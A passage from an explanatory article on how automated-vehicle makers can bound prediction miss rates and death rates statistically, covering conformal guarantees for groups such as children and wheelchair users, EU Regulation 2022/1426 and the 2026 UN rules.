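Even with enough data, the result would probably be useless. At the highway predictor's measured miss rate, nine billion windows would include about 1.5 million misses. The threshold would have to fall until the prediction sets contained all of them, and a car that avoided such large sets could hardly move in traffic.

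A manufacturer with 460 million miles of driving could also count deaths directly. If there were none, and the software had not changed, the manufacturer could say with 99% confidence that the death rate is at most one per 100 million miles. But cars exactly as safe as that limit would have a 1% chance of driving that far without a death. For an even chance, their true death rate would have to be about one-seventh of the limit.

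The benchmark also needs checking. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. They cover all public roads and count anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash, including people outside the vehicles. A car that drives only on highways needs a benchmark from similar highways. The death rate per window also depends on speed. At 20 mph, roughly the average in the US-101 recordings, 100 million miles contain six billion windows instead of two billion, so the same death rate per mile gives a third of the rate per window.

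### From misses to crashes

These comparisons treat every miss as a death, but most misses are probably harmless, and crashes also happen without misses. The death rate is therefore

deaths per hour = (misses per hour × share of misses that lead to a death) + deaths per hour without a miss.

At 60 mph, one death per 100 million miles is 6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour. Assuming no deaths occur for other reasons, a car with 0.47 misses an hour can meet that rate only if at most one miss in 780,000 leads to a death. With seven tracked vehicles, the limit is one miss in 5.5 million.

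Chen and colleagues do not estimate this share in their highway study. They acknowledge that their miss rate is too high for real driving and write that the relationship between prediction errors and crashes "needs further research". Their simulations couldn't measure this relationship because the simulated drivers chose only manoeuvres that the predictor had accepted.

An engineer could estimate the share in four steps:

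1. Record every prediction set, the planned path and what each person did.
2. Find the misses and measure how close each one came to a collision.
3. Replay each miss in simulation with small changes in speed, timing and distance, weighting each variation by how often it occurs on the road.
4. Use crash records to estimate how often a collision of a given type and speed is fatal.

Suppose the engineer examines 10,000 independent misses and finds no collisions. Then, with 99% confidence, at most 0.046% of misses lead to a collision. Combined with the bound of 0.47 misses an hour, this gives a rate of at most one collision every 4,600 hours, or about 280,000 miles at 60 mph. The combined figure has at least 98% confidence, because each of the two bounds has a 1% chance of being wrong.

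Showing directly that fewer than one miss in 780,000 is fatal would take 3.6 million misses without a death. At 0.47 misses an hour, that is 7.7 million hours of driving, the same as before. Splitting the problem into stages therefore saves driving only if simulations or existing crash records can supply the rare cases.

The European Commission's research centre gives advice on this kind of evidence in its guide to the EU's rules for automated vehicles, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). The guide describes tests that sample simulated scenarios and weight them by how often they occur. Another approach replays complete trips from real test drives with one particular software version and picks out events that came close to failure, which engineers can then vary in simulation. Replay is weaker for testing a new planner, because people in a recording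 can't react to a car that behaves differently.

Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simulated results are only as good as the scenarios and the models of how the system fails. They add that crash databases record severity in different ways and contain few of the most severe events, and that it is "not simple" to select the crashes that happened in conditions like those the vehicle will meet.

A third approach divides a failure rate between safeguards that would all have to fail together. If the predictor misses a dangerous manoeuvre once in 1,000 cases and an emergency brake fails once in 1,000, both fail once in a million cases if the failures are independent. An engineer can test each rate with thousands of cases instead of millions. But a child who runs out from behind a van may defeat both safeguards for the same reason, so the engineer also needs evidence that the failures are independent.

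### Who the average covers

A low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group, as in the earlier example of merges. NHTSA estimates that US road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, but Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) reports that cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high that year.

Suppose a shuttle's predictor misses 1% of pedestrians overall. If 4% of pedestrians are children, the predictor could miss a quarter of all children and nobody else. If 0.5% use wheelchairs, it could miss every one of them, and that would account for only half of the 1%. This is a realistic concern if the predictor was trained mainly on walking adults.

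An assessor can calculate the worst-case miss rate for any group by dividing the overall bound by the group's share of cases. The highway study's bound of 0.039% limits misses to 3.9% in a group that makes up 1% of cases, and to 39% in a group that makes up 0.1%. A manoeuvre that makes up 0.039% of cases or less could be missed every time without breaking the bound. The calculation applies only to groups in the calibration population, so a bound from US-101 traffic gives no information about pedestrians.

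Ideally, the same limit on misses would hold in every individual situation, but Vovk's proof, mentioned earlier, rules this out when measurements vary continuously, unless the engineer makes assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for intervals around a numerical forecast. To meet this limit, the intervals would need infinite average length in almost every situation. This is because exactly the same situation practically never occurs twice, so the calibration data contain no other case of it. Without further assumptions, people might behave quite differently there than in even the most similar recorded situations.

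Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker aim, which is a miss rate of at most ε in every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. There is a simple way to achieve it. Misses within a group are also misses overall, so

overall miss rate ≥ δ × (miss rate in the group).

If the overall miss rate is at most εδ, the miss rate is at most ε in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of cases. To keep the miss rate at or below 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, the engineer calibrates for 0.01% overall. The average guarantee then needs at least 9,999 calibration cases, instead of the 99 needed for 1% overall, and the prediction sets become much larger. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

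Protecting fewer groups is more practical. The engineer can list the important ones before calibration, such as children, wheelchair users, cyclists and people crossing at night. Calibrating each group separately requires groups that don't overlap, but a child may also be crossing at night. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method that allows overlapping groups. The threshold for a scene is a basic value plus an adjustment for each group the scene belongs to. If the basic radius is 1 metre and the adjustments are 0.4 metres for children and 0.2 metres for people crossing at night, the radius for a child crossing at night is 1.6 metres.

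With k groups, N independent calibration cases and a group that makes up a share p of cases, they prove that the average miss rate in the group is between

ε − k/((N + 1)p) and ε.

The upper limit on the group's miss rate protects people in the group, while the lower limit indicates how cautious the method may become. With ten groups, 10,000 cases and a group that makes up 0.5% of them, the fraction is 20 percentage points. For a 1% target, the lower limit is then below zero, so the theorem doesn't prevent very large prediction sets for that group. Guaranteeing that the group's miss rate is within half a percentage point of the target would take 400,000 cases.

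These groups must depend on what the software can measure before it makes a prediction. Rare manoeuvres don't meet this requirement because the software can identify a driver's manoeuvre only after the prediction. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers overlapping groups defined by both the scene and the outcome, such as cyclists who swerve on wet roads.

An assessor can test the finished predictor on each group, whichever method the manufacturer used. If the predictor has no misses on 459 independent wheelchair users, the assessor can say with 99% confidence that its miss rate for wheelchair users is at most 1%. For the bounds on ten groups to hold together with 99% confidence, each group needs 688 people without a miss. People can label these test cases by hand, so the test can reveal a high miss rate among wheelchair users even if the vehicle's software doesn't recognise wheelchairs.

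### What regulators ask for

In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that the system will not increase the overall risk to occupants and other road users compared with manually driven vehicles. They must also show this for each safety-relevant scenario, so a low average risk across all driving is not enough. For automated parking, the regulation requires special attention to avoiding pedestrians, "in particular with children and prams". Approval authorities spot-check the manufacturer's argument and carry out or require tests.

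The regulation lets the manufacturer define the acceptance criteria. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an example, based on EU accident data. At 60 mph, that is one death in 600 million miles, about a sixth of the 2026 US average rate. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence from driving alone would take 46 million hours without a death.

Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this figure is only an example and that the regulation prescribes no metric or method. Their voluntary guidance allows qualitative and quantitative measures, including death rates, injury rates, collision rates and impact energy. A bound from conformal prediction or a random convex program could therefore form part of the evidence, but the manufacturer would have to show how misses relate to harm. The guidance also recommends combining probabilistic results with qualitative arguments.

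The regulation uses "coverage" for how thoroughly tests cover the possible scenarios, whereas statisticians use it for how often a prediction set contains the outcome, so a submitted figure of 99% coverage could mean either. The regulation also states that the parameters of critical scenarios should not be limited to values already observed in databases. Calibration can't meet that requirement, because it only estimates how often events occur in the population that produced the data. A manufacturer still has to test foreseeable events that no recording contains.

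The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a global regulation for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 that takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will have to provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They will also have to monitor and report performance in service and store driving data. If they store the prediction sets too, these records could help show how often misses lead to crashes.

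### Rewriting a published claim

In the highway study, Chen and colleagues explain that "with probability 99%, the false negative rate is below" the bound they calculated. For their largest calibration set, the claim becomes:

> With 99% confidence, the false negative rate is below 0.039%.

The number needs correcting first, to the 0.044% calculated earlier. The published 0.039% holds with about 96% confidence.

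The claim should also define "false negative", because a reader may take it to mean that the system failed to detect a car or that a crash occurred. It should name the unit and the population. It should also state the theorem's conditions, because the study used calibration cases in choosing the base trajectories and its segments were not independent.

The theorem supports this version:

> Suppose the network and the 17 base trajectories are fixed in advance, and 63,786 three-second driving segments are drawn independently from one population and used to set the thresholds. Then, with probability at least 99% over the draw of those segments, the predictor will reject the base trajectory nearest to the driver's actual path in at most 0.044% of new segments from the same population.
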